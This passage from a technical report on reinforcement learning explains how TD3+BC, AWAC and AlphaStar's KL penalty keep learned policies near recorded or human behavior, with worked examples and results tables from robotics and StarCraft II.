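With a fixed λ, larger rewards drive the actor as far from the data as the joint allows, and smaller ones make it nearly copy the demonstrator. Dividing by the mean keeps the balance between the Q term and the cloning term the same when the reward scale changes. It also keeps the Q term from gaining weight when overestimation inflates all the Q-values together.

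The division corrects for the scale of the rewards but not for a constant added to them. If the robot gets a bonus of 10 on every step of a task that never ends, each Q-value rises by 1,000. The differences in Q-value between torques stay the same, so the best policy does too. But the mean is now 1,100, λ falls to about 0.0023, and the actor outputs a torque of 0.02 instead of 0.25. A developer whose rewards include a large constant would need a larger α or another of the rules for setting the coefficient.

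### Results on logged robot data

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. They used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with five datasets for each: one from a random policy, one from a half-trained policy ("medium"), one from the half-trained policy's training history ("medium-replay"), one from an expert, and one mixing half-trained and expert play. Scores are scaled to 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert, so an expert would total about 1,500 across all 15 datasets.

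They compared it with two of the strongest methods of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. Fisher-BRC trains a generative model of the data and builds the critic on top of it.

| Method | Total score | Time for a million training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 595.3 | not reported |
| CQL | 764.3 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 | 2 h 12 min |
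| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 39 min |

The difference of 4.7 points between TD3+BC and Fisher-BRC is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two perform about equally well. TD3+BC ran in less than a third of the time Fisher-BRC took, and it added under five seconds to the running time of TD3. The CQL figure needs more caution because it comes from a rerun of the published code, which scores lower than the original CQL paper reported.

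Training on reward as well as imitation beat imitation alone mostly when the demonstrator was mediocre. On data from a half-trained policy, TD3+BC scored 99.5 on Hopper and 79.7 on Walker2d, while cloning scored 30.0 and 11.4. Expert data from HalfCheetah left no room for improvement, and TD3+BC scored 105.7 to cloning's 105.2. TD3+BC learned little from random data, scoring 11.0 on Hopper and 1.4 on Walker2d. It also did badly in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Its score fell from 78.6 in the simplest maze to zero in one of the large ones.

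### With less imitation, and with more

When Fujimoto and Gu removed the cloning term, TD3 alone scored high only on some of the random datasets. That exception fits the explanation, since random actions are spread widely and the critic has to extrapolate less. Removing the Q term, which leaves only cloning, also lowered scores. Removing the rescaling of the states lowered them the least.

When they varied α, the results hardly changed between 2 and 3. Scores fell on some of the datasets at α = 1, where imitation is stronger, and on some at α = 4, where it is weaker. On many datasets, though, changing α within this whole range did little harm. In the one-joint example, α = 1 and α = 4 correspond to torques of 0.1 and 0.4.

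The value 2.5 came from trying five settings on two of the Hopper datasets, which required running the trained policies in the simulator. Someone with only logged data could not do this. Fujimoto and Gu's rule of thumb for such cases is to strengthen the imitation if the Q-values diverge and weaken it if the policy performs no better than the demonstrator.

Performance remained unstable at every setting. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. The two were close for a TD3 policy trained online, but for the policies trained offline, including TD3+BC's, the worst episode was often far below the average. Scores also swung widely from one evaluation to the next near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped.

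Fujimoto and Gu suspect the cause is that the policy reaches states absent from the data and generalizes poorly there. Randomness in the policy can't be the cause, because TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state. The cloning term would do little about unfamiliar states, because it compares actions only in recorded ones. A policy that is slightly off at each step can still drift to a state where it has no guidance from the critic or the recorded actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had listed choosing familiar actions and returning to familiar states as separate goals of offline learning.

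### How TD3+BC compares with newer methods

TD3+BC remains a common baseline. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of algorithms for changing environments, includes it as one of the standard offline methods. But it is no longer among the strongest methods, even on the D4RL tasks. *UNIQ* (2026) lists scores for nine of these tasks, taken from *CORL* (2022), a library that runs many offline methods in a common framework. The average scores are 50.4 for behavior cloning, 76.4 for TD3+BC, 78.3 for CQL, 81.6 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) and 89.7 for ReBRAC. CQL is slightly ahead of TD3+BC here, though it trailed by more than 200 points in the 2021 totals, which came from an earlier version of the datasets and included the random and expert data.

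Scores can differ as much between implementations of one method as between methods. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 41.5 for TD3+BC on the training-history data of Walker2d, while *CORL* reports 85.6. Kang and colleagues raised the total score of another offline method by a third just by changing details such as the normalization of its network layers.

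ReBRAC, the strongest of the five methods in that comparison, extends TD3+BC with larger networks, larger batches, layer normalization and a second cloning penalty in the critic's targets. Its users also tune the coefficients for each task. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC, and *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly an untuned version of it.

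Such tuning makes comparisons harder to interpret. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that many offline papers choose their settings by running policies in the simulator and don't say how often. They reimplemented the main methods and measured how well each performs when a developer can test candidate policies for only a limited number of episodes. ReBRAC came first for at least one episode limit on five of nine datasets and IQL on four, and no method did well on all nine. In their code, TD3+BC trains in 3.1 minutes and CQL in 9.8, so TD3+BC is still faster, but by less than in 2021.

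Researchers have also moved to OGBench, a newer and harder collection of tasks. Methods had saturated the D4RL tasks by 2024, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026). On OGBench, papers such as *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use ReBRAC instead of TD3+BC as the baseline. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) reports average OGBench scores of 74.8 for the new version, 52.3 for the next-best method, 31.0 for the original ReBRAC and 2.8 for behavior cloning.

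ReBRAC-v2 still divides by the mean absolute Q-value and pulls the actor toward recorded actions. Its actor can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state, so one of its cloning terms rewards giving the recorded action high probability. Two others penalize the squared distance to that action, as TD3+BC does, and the absolute distance. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the distance terms, the average score on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4, and retuning the remaining coefficient raised it only to 18.7. Removing the probability term instead and retuning left the average at 57.7. Some of the progress since 2021 comes from changes other than better imitation. Changing only the optimizer cut the score by 65 percent, and the whole recipe came from a search over about 600 configurations, scored in the simulator.

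In TD3+BC, the cloning term acts on a single actor, which both supplies the next-state actions for the critic's targets and controls the robot. Only the actions in the targets feed the critic's overestimates back into its training, so it matters more that those actions stay near the data. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) separates the two roles. Its target actor stays closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's actor does, while the policy it deploys moves farther away. The paper cautions that these distances don't show that the critic has become more accurate.

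TD3+BC and ReBRAC train the actor to imitate every recorded action equally, whether good or bad. Jackson and colleagues changed only ReBRAC's cloning loss, giving more weight to recorded actions with a higher estimated advantage. Their variant outperformed ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets and did worse at every budget on one.

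## How does AWAC stay near the data without a penalty?

TD3+BC learns from a fixed dataset and then stops. Developers often want a robot to start from old recordings and then keep improving through practice. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that the constraints that make offline training work can slow this later practice. Its method, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), trains the actor only by cloning recorded actions, but it copies an action more strongly if the critic rates it highly. The objective has no penalty for distance from the data.

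### What goes wrong when practice begins

Nair and colleagues first tested existing methods on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. The old data were 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts by a policy cloned from those demonstrations.

Soft Actor–Critic (SAC) learned about as slowly with these data in its replay buffer as without them. Nair and colleagues then pretrained the actor by behavioral cloning so that it would start from reasonable behavior. Its performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning, and afterwards it did about as well as an agent trained from scratch. They attribute this to extrapolation error, since cloning improves the actor but doesn't correct the critic's errors. Fine-tuning eventually corrects them, but by then the actor has lost what it copied. Even a short drop in performance can be unsafe on a real robot.

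BEAR, an offline method that restricts the actor to actions that are likely enough under its model of the behavior policy, performed much better than SAC at the end of offline training but then improved very slowly during online training. When Nair and colleagues loosened its constraint, the initial drop in performance came back.

Nair and colleagues suspect that the behavior model causes the slow improvement. An offline method fits this model once, but during practice the buffer fills with actions from a series of newer policies, and the model must be updated to fit them. In the HalfCheetah runs, the model assigned lower probability to the buffer's actions as new data arrived. A constraint based on a poorly fitted model can keep the actor from choosing good actions that the agent has already tried. The measurement shows only that the poor fit and the slow improvement occurred together, but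 it gave Nair and colleagues a reason to look for a constraint that needs no behavior model.

### Deriving the update

In each state, AWAC looks for the policy with the highest average advantage within a fixed KL distance of π_b, the behavior policy of the buffer:

maximize  Σ π(a) · A(s, a)  subject to  KL(π, π_b) ≤ ε

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty. This gives the reverse-KL objective from the start of this report, with λ in place of β, so the best policy has the same form:

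π_opt(a) = π_b(a) · exp(A(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

A larger λ means stronger imitation here, whereas in TD3+BC it means weaker imitation.

The formula still contains π_b, which nobody knows. AWAC gets rid of it in the next step, when it fits the actor network π_θ to this optimum by minimizing KL(π_opt, π_θ). Apart from a constant, this divergence equals

−Σ π_opt(a) · log π_θ(a) = −(1/Z(s)) · Σ π_b(a) · exp(A(s, a)/λ) · log π_θ(a)

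The sum on the right is an average over actions drawn from π_b, and the buffer consists of such actions. AWAC can therefore estimate it by sampling from the buffer, without knowing the probability of any action under π_b. Leaving out Z(s), the actor's objective is

maximize  E[exp(A(s, a)/λ) · log π_θ(a)]  over states and actions from the buffer

This is behavior cloning with a weight on each example. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_θ, π_opt), would again require log π_b, and therefore the behavior model. It would also average over actions sampled from the actor, for which the critic may have to extrapolate.

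Leaving out Z(s) changes how much each state counts in training but not which actions the objective favors within a state. Nair and colleagues also tried estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions. The success rate fell from 98 to 84 percent when a simulated hand had to turn a pen, and from 95 percent to zero when it had to open a door. They suspect that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction.

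### A worked example

Suppose half of the attempts to open a door in the buffer are finger turns, which succeed 10 percent of the time. Another 40 percent are palm presses, which succeed 40 percent of the time, and the last 10 percent are wrist hooks, which succeed 90 percent of the time. A policy that chooses movements in these proportions opens the door in 30 percent of attempts, so the advantages of the three movements are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The table uses the two values of λ from the AWAC experiments, 1 for standard simulated robots and 0.3 for manipulation.

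| Movement | Share of buffer | Advantage | Weight at λ = 1 | New policy at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.3 | New policy at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with the fingers | 50% | −0.2 | 0.82 | 39.6% | 0.51 | 16.5% |
| Press with the palm | 40% | 0.1 | 1.11 | 42.8% | 1.40 | 35.9% |
| Hook with the wrist | 10% | 0.6 | 1.82 | 17.6% | 7.39 | 47.6% |

The new policy opens the door in 37 percent of attempts at λ = 1 and 59 percent at λ = 0.3. With a very large λ, AWAC amounts to plain behavior cloning, as *CAWR* (2025) notes. The buffer contains no instance of striking the door, so no training example raises that action's probability, however high the critic's estimate of its value. As in TD3+BC, keeping the actor near recorded actions also protects the critic's targets.

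The update uses λ but not ε, so a developer who fixes λ doesn't control the actual KL distance, which varies with the advantages. Nair and colleagues describe choosing the limit as an open difficulty. Adjusting λ to hold the distance constant would require π_b, which AWAC was designed to do without.

### How the constraint moves with the buffer

During practice, AWAC adds the agent's attempts to the same buffer, so π_b becomes a mixture of the old recordings and all the policies the agent has used since. Suppose the agent practises with the policy in the last column until half of the buffer is its own attempts. Wrist hooks then make up 29 percent of the movements in the buffer. With λ still at 0.3 and the success rates unchanged, the next update raises the probability of a wrist hook to 75 percent, and the policy succeeds in 76 percent of attempts. If π_b had stayed at the original recordings,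 the optimum would have remained at 48 percent wrist hooks.

The policy can therefore move far from the demonstrations in a series of steps, each limited relative to the current buffer. In RLHF, the reference is normally the unchanged SFT model, so for a given reward, the same β always lets the policy move the same total distance from it. AWAC's constraint loosens only as much as practice produces better actions. Failed attempts also enter the buffer, but they get low weights if the critic estimates their value correctly.

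### Results on simulated and real robots

The main simulated tests used a five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen to a given orientation, open a latched door or carry a ball to a target. The reward depended only on whether the task was done. For each task, Nair and colleagues used 25 human demonstrations and 500 more attempts generated by a cloned policy.

| Task | Cloning the old data | AWAC after practice |
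|---|---|---|
| Turn the pen | 76% | 98% |
| Open the door | 0% | 95% |
| Carry the ball | 1% | 54% |

AWAC solved the pen task after 120,000 steps of practice, about 20 minutes of robot time. The other methods made some progress on the pen but largely failed on the door and the ball within the same number of steps. On simpler simulated robots with more informative rewards, AWAC's lead was smaller. For example, SAC with a cloning loss matched it on HalfCheetah, but no other method matched it on all three robots.

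Nair and colleagues then trained three real robots. A three-fingered claw had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, an arm with a hook had to open a drawer, and a four-fingered hand on an arm had to move an object to the center of a table. The old data consisted of 10 to 19 demonstrations per task and 50 to 500 attempts by a cloned policy. After offline training, AWAC performed about as well as the best alternative. It then improved steadily, while the others improved slowly or not at all. Nair and colleagues suggest that a better starting policy collects better data, which matters most when reward is rare. They compared only four methods because real trials take so long.

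The AWAC paper also reports results on 12 of the D4RL datasets, first offline and then after 500,000 steps of practice. AWAC's average score was 44.8 offline, close to BEAR's 46.0, and practice raised it to 74.2. Practice did not improve BEAR and often made it worse. Old data could still limit AWAC's improvement. On HalfCheetah, practice raised the score from 2.2 to 52.9 when the agent started from random data, but only from 37.4 to 41.1 when it started from a half-trained policy's data. Perhaps the half-trained policy's consistent actions stayed in the buffer and kept pulling the actor toward them. The ForgER experiments found a similar effect when demonstrations stayed in the batches too long.

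### Other forms of advantage-weighted cloning

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and MARWIL used exponential weights before AWAC, but both estimate advantages from the rewards that followed each action in the recordings. If someone grips a handle well and then slips, the recorded return makes the grip look bad. AWAC's critic instead estimates how well the current policy would do after that grip, so AWAC can combine a good start from one recording with a good finish from another. In the HalfCheetah study, AWR and MARWIL learned about ten times more slowly than the methods with such a critic. Critic-regularized regression (CRR), published the same year as AWAC, has an equivalent actor update but studies purely offline training.

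Because the weights are exponential, a few examples can dominate training. At λ = 0.3, an advantage of 0.9 gives a weight of 20, where *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) caps the weights for stability. *Learning to Fold* (2026) limits advantages to between −2 and 2 when training its cloth-folding robot, which took first place online and second offline in a robotics competition. The paper also applies the weights by drawing high-advantage frames more often instead of scaling the loss, so the computer rarely loads images of poor actions.

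Weighted cloning can produce slow policies. In a laundry-folding test, *π\*0.6* (2025) found that AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower than those trained by a method that conditions the policy on the advantage.

### Does weighted cloning waste the critic's knowledge?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue that weighted cloning uses only part of what a critic has learned. They trained critics on fixed data and extracted policies from the same critic in three ways. The first was AWR. The second, like TD3+BC, updated the actor by gradient ascent on the Q-function and added a cloning term. The third sampled several actions from a cloned policy and took the one with the highest Q-value.

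The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs, with different amounts of data for the critic and the policy. Park and colleagues tuned the main setting of each extraction method separately in every case. The direct gradient did as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. These are some of the average scores with critics trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL):

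| Task | AWR | Direct gradient with cloning | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Ant maze with varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Kitchen arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy's data | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Park and colleagues give three possible reasons. One is that AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded ones. In the one-joint example from the TD3+BC section, the recorded torque was 0 and the critic scored larger torques higher. TD3+BC moved the torque to 0.25, but weighted cloning would output 0 at any λ, because the data contains no better action to copy.

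Another reason is that large weights concentrate influence in a few examples. A standard measure of the effective number of examples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the door example, 100 recorded movements count as about 92 at λ = 1, 38 at λ = 0.3 and only 11 at λ = 0.1. A developer who lowers λ to make more use of the critic therefore trains the actor on less data in effect. Park and colleagues found severe overfitting when they combined a small dataset with strong weighting.

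The weights are also always positive, so AWR never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. In the door example, a finger turn loses probability only because the buffer contains better movements from the same state. With continuous readings from a robot, almost every recorded state is unique, and a large network could in theory reproduce the single action recorded in each, good or bad, just as ordinary cloning would.

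Park and colleagues conclude that developers should always prefer the direct gradient, but their experiments could not measure one benefit of AWAC. They trained each critic before any actor, so a poor actor could not corrupt it. In AWAC, the actor supplies actions for the critic's targets, and keeping those actions within the data helps protect the critic. The direct gradient's largest gains also came on exploratory data, where the critic had seen a wide variety of actions and presumably had to extrapolate less.

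Later papers disagree about how far to trust the critic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) defends weighted cloning by arguing that a direct gradient can push the policy toward actions with little support in the data, and that it needs careful balancing against the cloning term. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) chooses AWR because its actions stay within the recorded range. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which extraction method worked better depended on the critic. On a medium-sized ant maze, the direct gradient did better with two kinds of critic and clearly worse with a third.

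Other researchers combine the two approaches. An advantage-weighted variant of ReBRAC from Jackson and colleagues beat IQL, whose actor learns by weighted cloning alone, at every testing budget on seven of nine datasets. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps weighted cloning but first uses the critic to improve each recorded action within a small neighborhood, so the actor can learn actions better than any in the data.

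*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) questions whether weighted cloning stays closer to the data. Lin and colleagues marked out the region that should contain 95 percent of a cloned policy's actions and counted how often other policies left it. A policy trained with CRR's weights did so 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for a TD3-style policy. Leaving this region doesn't always mean leaving the data, because a policy can learn to favor rare but successful recorded actions, such as the wrist hook. Lin and colleagues prefer to leave the cloned actor unchanged and use the critic to choose among its samples. With an IQL critic, this raised average success on 30 tasks from 47.9 to 68.5 percent. The approach is essentially the third method in Park and colleagues' study, where it usually scored below the direct gradient.

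Park and colleagues limit their conclusion to continuous actions such as torques. The direct gradient depends on how the Q-value changes when the action changes slightly, but there is no slight change from one word to another. Weighted cloning requires only the probability of the recorded action, so it works for words as well as torques. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) applies a version of it to language models.

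## What did AlphaStar gain from a penalty for leaving human play?

AlphaStar is a program that DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, a war game in which two players build bases and command armies in real time. Its training has the same outline as RLHF. A network first learned to imitate human players, and reinforcement learning then improved it, with a KL penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the imitator. This copy was the reference policy and never changed, unlike the one in AWAC. The reward was the true result of the match, which is not the case in RLHF.

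In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which in 2019 ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players on the game's official server. They also measured how much each use of human data added, and theirs is one of the few large experiments to isolate the effect of a penalty for leaving human play.

### Why trial and error does not find new strategies

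An action in StarCraft II consists of a command, the units that carry it out and a target, so there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A match lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. The win-loss reward comes only at the end and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might win more matches with air units, but only after it has put up the right buildings, produced the aircraft and learned to fly them well. Vinyals and colleagues point out that adding air units and using them clumsily makes the agent worse. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, and does so before the agent has found out what they can do.

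*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, gives a more detailed example. The Banshee is an aircraft that can turn invisible and harass an unprepared opponent. To use it, a player has to scout the opponent's defenses, build a series of structures, produce the aircraft, research its cloak, and then cloak, uncloak and retreat at the right moments. Leaving out any step is worse than never trying the strategy, so the agent must discover the whole strategy at once.

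A rough calculation shows how unlikely that is. Suppose a strategy needs 1,000 correct decisions in a row. An agent that gets each one right 90 percent of the time completes the strategy in fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds in about 37 percent of attempts. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because real strategies tolerate some mistakes and many different actions have similar effects. But the chance of finishing still rises steeply with the quality of each decision, which imitation improves. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post that accompanied the results, puts the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost zero, even with strong self-play.

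### From 971,000 replays to a league of agents

The supervised stage used 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22 percent. The developers trained one network by behavior cloning for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units and buildings.

People play in many different styles, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted one network to reproduce them all. They extracted a *strategy statistic*, written z, from every replay. It records the first 20 buildings and units the player built, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the match. The network receives z as an input, so it can imitate a particular opening on request. They set z to zero in 10 percent of the training examples, so the network also learned to play without a specified strategy.

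The developers then fine-tuned the network on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players, rated above 6,200. In Protoss mirror matches, this raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87 to 96 percent.

Reinforcement learning started from these fine-tuned networks and used human data in two further ways. The KL penalty stayed in the loss throughout training, and the agent received extra rewards for following a strategy. The developers drew a z at random from the human data and rewarded the agent for staying close to it. For the opening, they measured closeness by the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. For the rest, they counted the entries that differed between the two lists of units, buildings and upgrades. Each type of extra reward was active with a probability of 25 percent, so the agent could often ignore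 it and choose its own plan.

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of single actions, so an agent could satisfy it fairly well while always choosing the same common opening. The strategy rewards, which are also imitation terms, concern the plan for a whole match. Because z changes from match to match, they keep the agent practising openings it would otherwise drop.

The opponents came from a *league*, a growing collection of agents and their saved copies. For each race, one main agent trained against itself and past players, especially those it found hard to beat. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Main exploiters restarted from the supervised network each time they added a copy to the league, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. The exploiters therefore kept returning to human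 play as a starting point for finding new weaknesses. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### What the KL term compares

Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty as the KL divergence between the supervised policy, which imitates human play, and the current one. Their paper doesn't give the direction of the divergence or the penalty's coefficient, and it leaves the details of the algorithm to separate pseudocode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, rebuilt a small version of AlphaStar from the paper and the pseudocode. According to their account, the penalty applies to games that the agent has played. It therefore compares the two policies in situations the agent has reached, including some that no person would have reached.

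The direction would matter. Suppose that at some point in a match the supervised policy chooses air units 20 percent of the time and ground units 80 percent, and reinforcement learning gradually lowers the share of air units toward zero.

| Agent's probability of air units | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 1.34 | 0.22 |

As in the door example, forward KL has no upper limit when the agent drops an option, while reverse KL here never exceeds log(1/0.8), about 0.22. Vinyals and colleagues say they wanted the agent to keep using a wide variety of human strategies throughout training, which forward KL would encourage more strongly. They also cite earlier work on policy distillation, in which one network learns to match the outputs of another. Neither fact shows which direction they used, so AlphaStar's success is not evidence for forward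 or reverse KL.

### How much each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of human data by training agents with increasing amounts of it and rating them on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points. They set the rating of a bot that never acts to 0. On this scale, the game's Very Easy bot scores 418 and its Elite bot scores 603.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
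|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Supervised training, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, reinforcement learning produced an agent far weaker than the Very Easy bot. Starting from the supervised network solved most of that problem, but further training added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. With the KL penalty, training added 464 points. The 380-point difference corresponds to the agent trained with the penalty winning very roughly 70 to 85 percent of its games against the one trained without it. It is also larger than the 284 points that both kinds of exploiter together added in the same simplified setting.

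So a good starting point was not enough, and the agent also had to be kept from leaving it too soon. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others, and ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones. The agent then practises the others less, plays them worse, and chooses them even less often. A penalty for dropping the harder strategies can interrupt this cycle until the agent has learned to use them properly. SAC's cloned actor suffered a similar loss in the AWAC experiments, although Nair and colleagues blamed the critic's errors. The AlphaStar ratings are consistent with DeepMind's explanation but don't test it directly, because they measure strength rather than variety.

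In the table, Vinyals and colleagues added the KL penalty first and the strategy statistic second, and they report no agent with the statistic alone. If the two have overlapping effects, the penalty's measured gain includes the overlap, and the 140 points from adding the statistic understate what it could do without the penalty.

The experiments were also much simpler than the full training, with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss matches, and no exploiters in the league. Each run stopped at 10 billion steps. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) estimate in *TStarBot-X* that each main agent in the full league saved 86 copies, one for every 2 billion steps, or about 170 billion steps in total. The comparison therefore covers roughly the first 6 percent of a full run. A penalty can speed up early learning and still hold the agent back later, as the demonstrations did in the Lunar Lander experiments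 with ForgER. Vinyals and colleagues report no run in which they removed the penalty partway or changed its weight, and their results don't show whether it hurt performance by the end of a full run.

The choice of opponents may also have favored agents trained on human data. Choi reports that each rating rests on 11,000 full games, so luck in individual matches plays little part. But the test opponents were agents from the full league and agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as building flying units early, and all of them came from training that drew on human play. An agent that has practiced against human strategies is likely to do well against such opponents, and its advantage might be smaller against opponents with a completely different style. The test was still sensible for a program that was going to play people.

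### Far above the players it imitated

The main evaluation took place on Battle.net, the game's official server, where AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Limits on its speed and its view of the map kept it roughly comparable with a person. The server rates players with a score called MMR.

| Race | Supervised agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
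| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The supervised agents had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84 percent of players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. By the server's rating formula, a player at the supervised average would lose almost every match against any of the final agents.

This gap reflects everything that happened after supervised training, including the league and weeks of computation, so we can infer little from it about how much the KL penalty contributed. But it does show that such a penalty need not hold an agent to the strength of its reference policy. AlphaStar's reference policy was of quite ordinary strength, and AlphaStar became far stronger even though the penalty applied until the end of training. The reference gave some probability to a great variety of actions. Vinyals and colleagues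 found, for example, that the supervised Protoss agent could build every unit in its army. An agent can improve a great deal by choosing better among actions that people sometimes take, and each such choice adds little to the KL penalty.

It is harder to say how human the final agents remained. Diego Schwimer, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, found AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely their own". Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published matches against people and found that in Zerg mirror matches it built only four types of fighting or support unit. They caution that one narrow strategy may be the best in that match-up. Still, the penalty and the strategy rewards evidently did not force the final agent to show the full variety of human play.

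Liu and colleagues argue that AlphaStar used so much human data that it was more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. Their own small agent doesn't test this claim, because they report that its final performance was poor. The ablation is evidence against the claim early in training, when using less human data made play much weaker. It is still unclear whether a weaker penalty would have led to better strategies after 100 billion steps.

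### A replication with less computing power

Han and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, built a similar agent called TStarBot-X. It first learned from 309,571 replays, and during training it played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. They used 288 graphics processors for 33 days, and estimated that AlphaStar's league processed data about 50 times as fast.

The agent became strong, winning every game against a Diamond league player and beating two players from the higher Master league 5–0 and 4–1. But the methods taken from AlphaStar did not preserve variety as Han and colleagues had hoped. When they copied AlphaStar's types of league agent, the whole league settled on a few kinds of unit within five days.

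They had kept both imitation terms. The penalty for leaving the supervised policy applied only in the first four minutes of each match, when players choose their openings, and each strategy reward was active with 25 percent probability, as in AlphaStar. Even so, the agent's openings moved steadily away from the human ones during reinforcement learning. The agent's play also depended less and less on the strategy statistic z, so changing z had little effect.

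Han and colleagues then kept the strategy rewards active all the time. After two days of training, the openings had stopped drifting, but the agent was improving much more slowly, both against its earlier versions and against the built-in bots. They went back to 25 percent. In this comparison, human-like openings conflicted directly with progress, at least over two days. The AlphaStar ablation lacks this kind of test. However, the two runs may also have differed in how opponents were chosen, so the rewards might not explain all of the slowdown.

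A penalty on individual actions can easily stay small when an agent changes its strategy. In StarCraft, a choice such as upgrading a main building to unlock new units may come up once in thousands of steps. In the air-unit example above, cutting the probability from 20 to 1 percent gave a forward KL of 0.43 in that one situation, or about 0.0004 per step when averaged over 1,000 steps. An agent that otherwise plays like a person can therefore drop an important option with almost no penalty.

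Han and colleagues dealt with this by adding imitation where they thought it mattered most. They wrote a few rules from expert knowledge, for example that a player who sees enemy aircraft should prepare the building that unlocks a particular anti-air unit. In these critical situations, and nowhere else, the loss included

KL(π_expert, π)

where π_expert is the action distribution that follows the rule. This is a forward KL. Without this term, Han and colleagues report, the agent failed to explore many critical strategies. They suggest removing it once the agent has explored the situations that the rules cover, and letting reinforcement learning improve on the rules.

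Han and colleagues also changed the reference policy. They fine-tuned the supervised network separately on six smaller sets of replays, each built around one unit or strategy, and used the resulting policies to initialize a new type of exploiter. Each of these exploiters was penalized for leaving its own starting policy, with a larger coefficient than the other agents had. A single policy that averages over all human play gives a rare strategy little probability, so staying near it does little to preserve that strategy. Six specialized references could hold six agents to different strategies. Together with other changes to the league, this produced a much wider range of units, and the main agent learned different responses to different opponents. Because several parts changed at once, the separate effect of the specialized references is unknown.

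### Diplomacy, where the others have to understand the agent

In StarCraft one player's gain is the other's loss, and an agent can win with a style that nobody understands. In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players compete for control of Europe, and a player seldom gets far without help from a neighbor. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the *no-press* version they may not talk, so they can cooperate only by interpreting each other's moves, which depends on shared habits.

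Self-play can teach an agent habits that fail with human partners. Suppose two players can each offer an alliance by making move A or move B, and both gain 1 if they choose the same move and nothing otherwise. People choose A 90 percent of the time. If an agent trained by self-play settles on B, it always matches its copies but matches human partners only 10 percent of the time. An agent that settled on A would match them 90 percent of the time. More self-play doesn't help, because B is already the best response to copies that choose B.

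A reverse-KL penalty for leaving human play, with coefficient λ, gives the best response to the other player the same exponential form as the optimal policy in RLHF. The expected gain is the reward, and λ takes the place of β. At λ = 0.2, only one policy is the best response to itself. It chooses A 99.9 percent of the time, so the agent follows the human convention more reliably than people do. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to rule out the other convention, so copies of the agent that nearly always choose B can again be stable.

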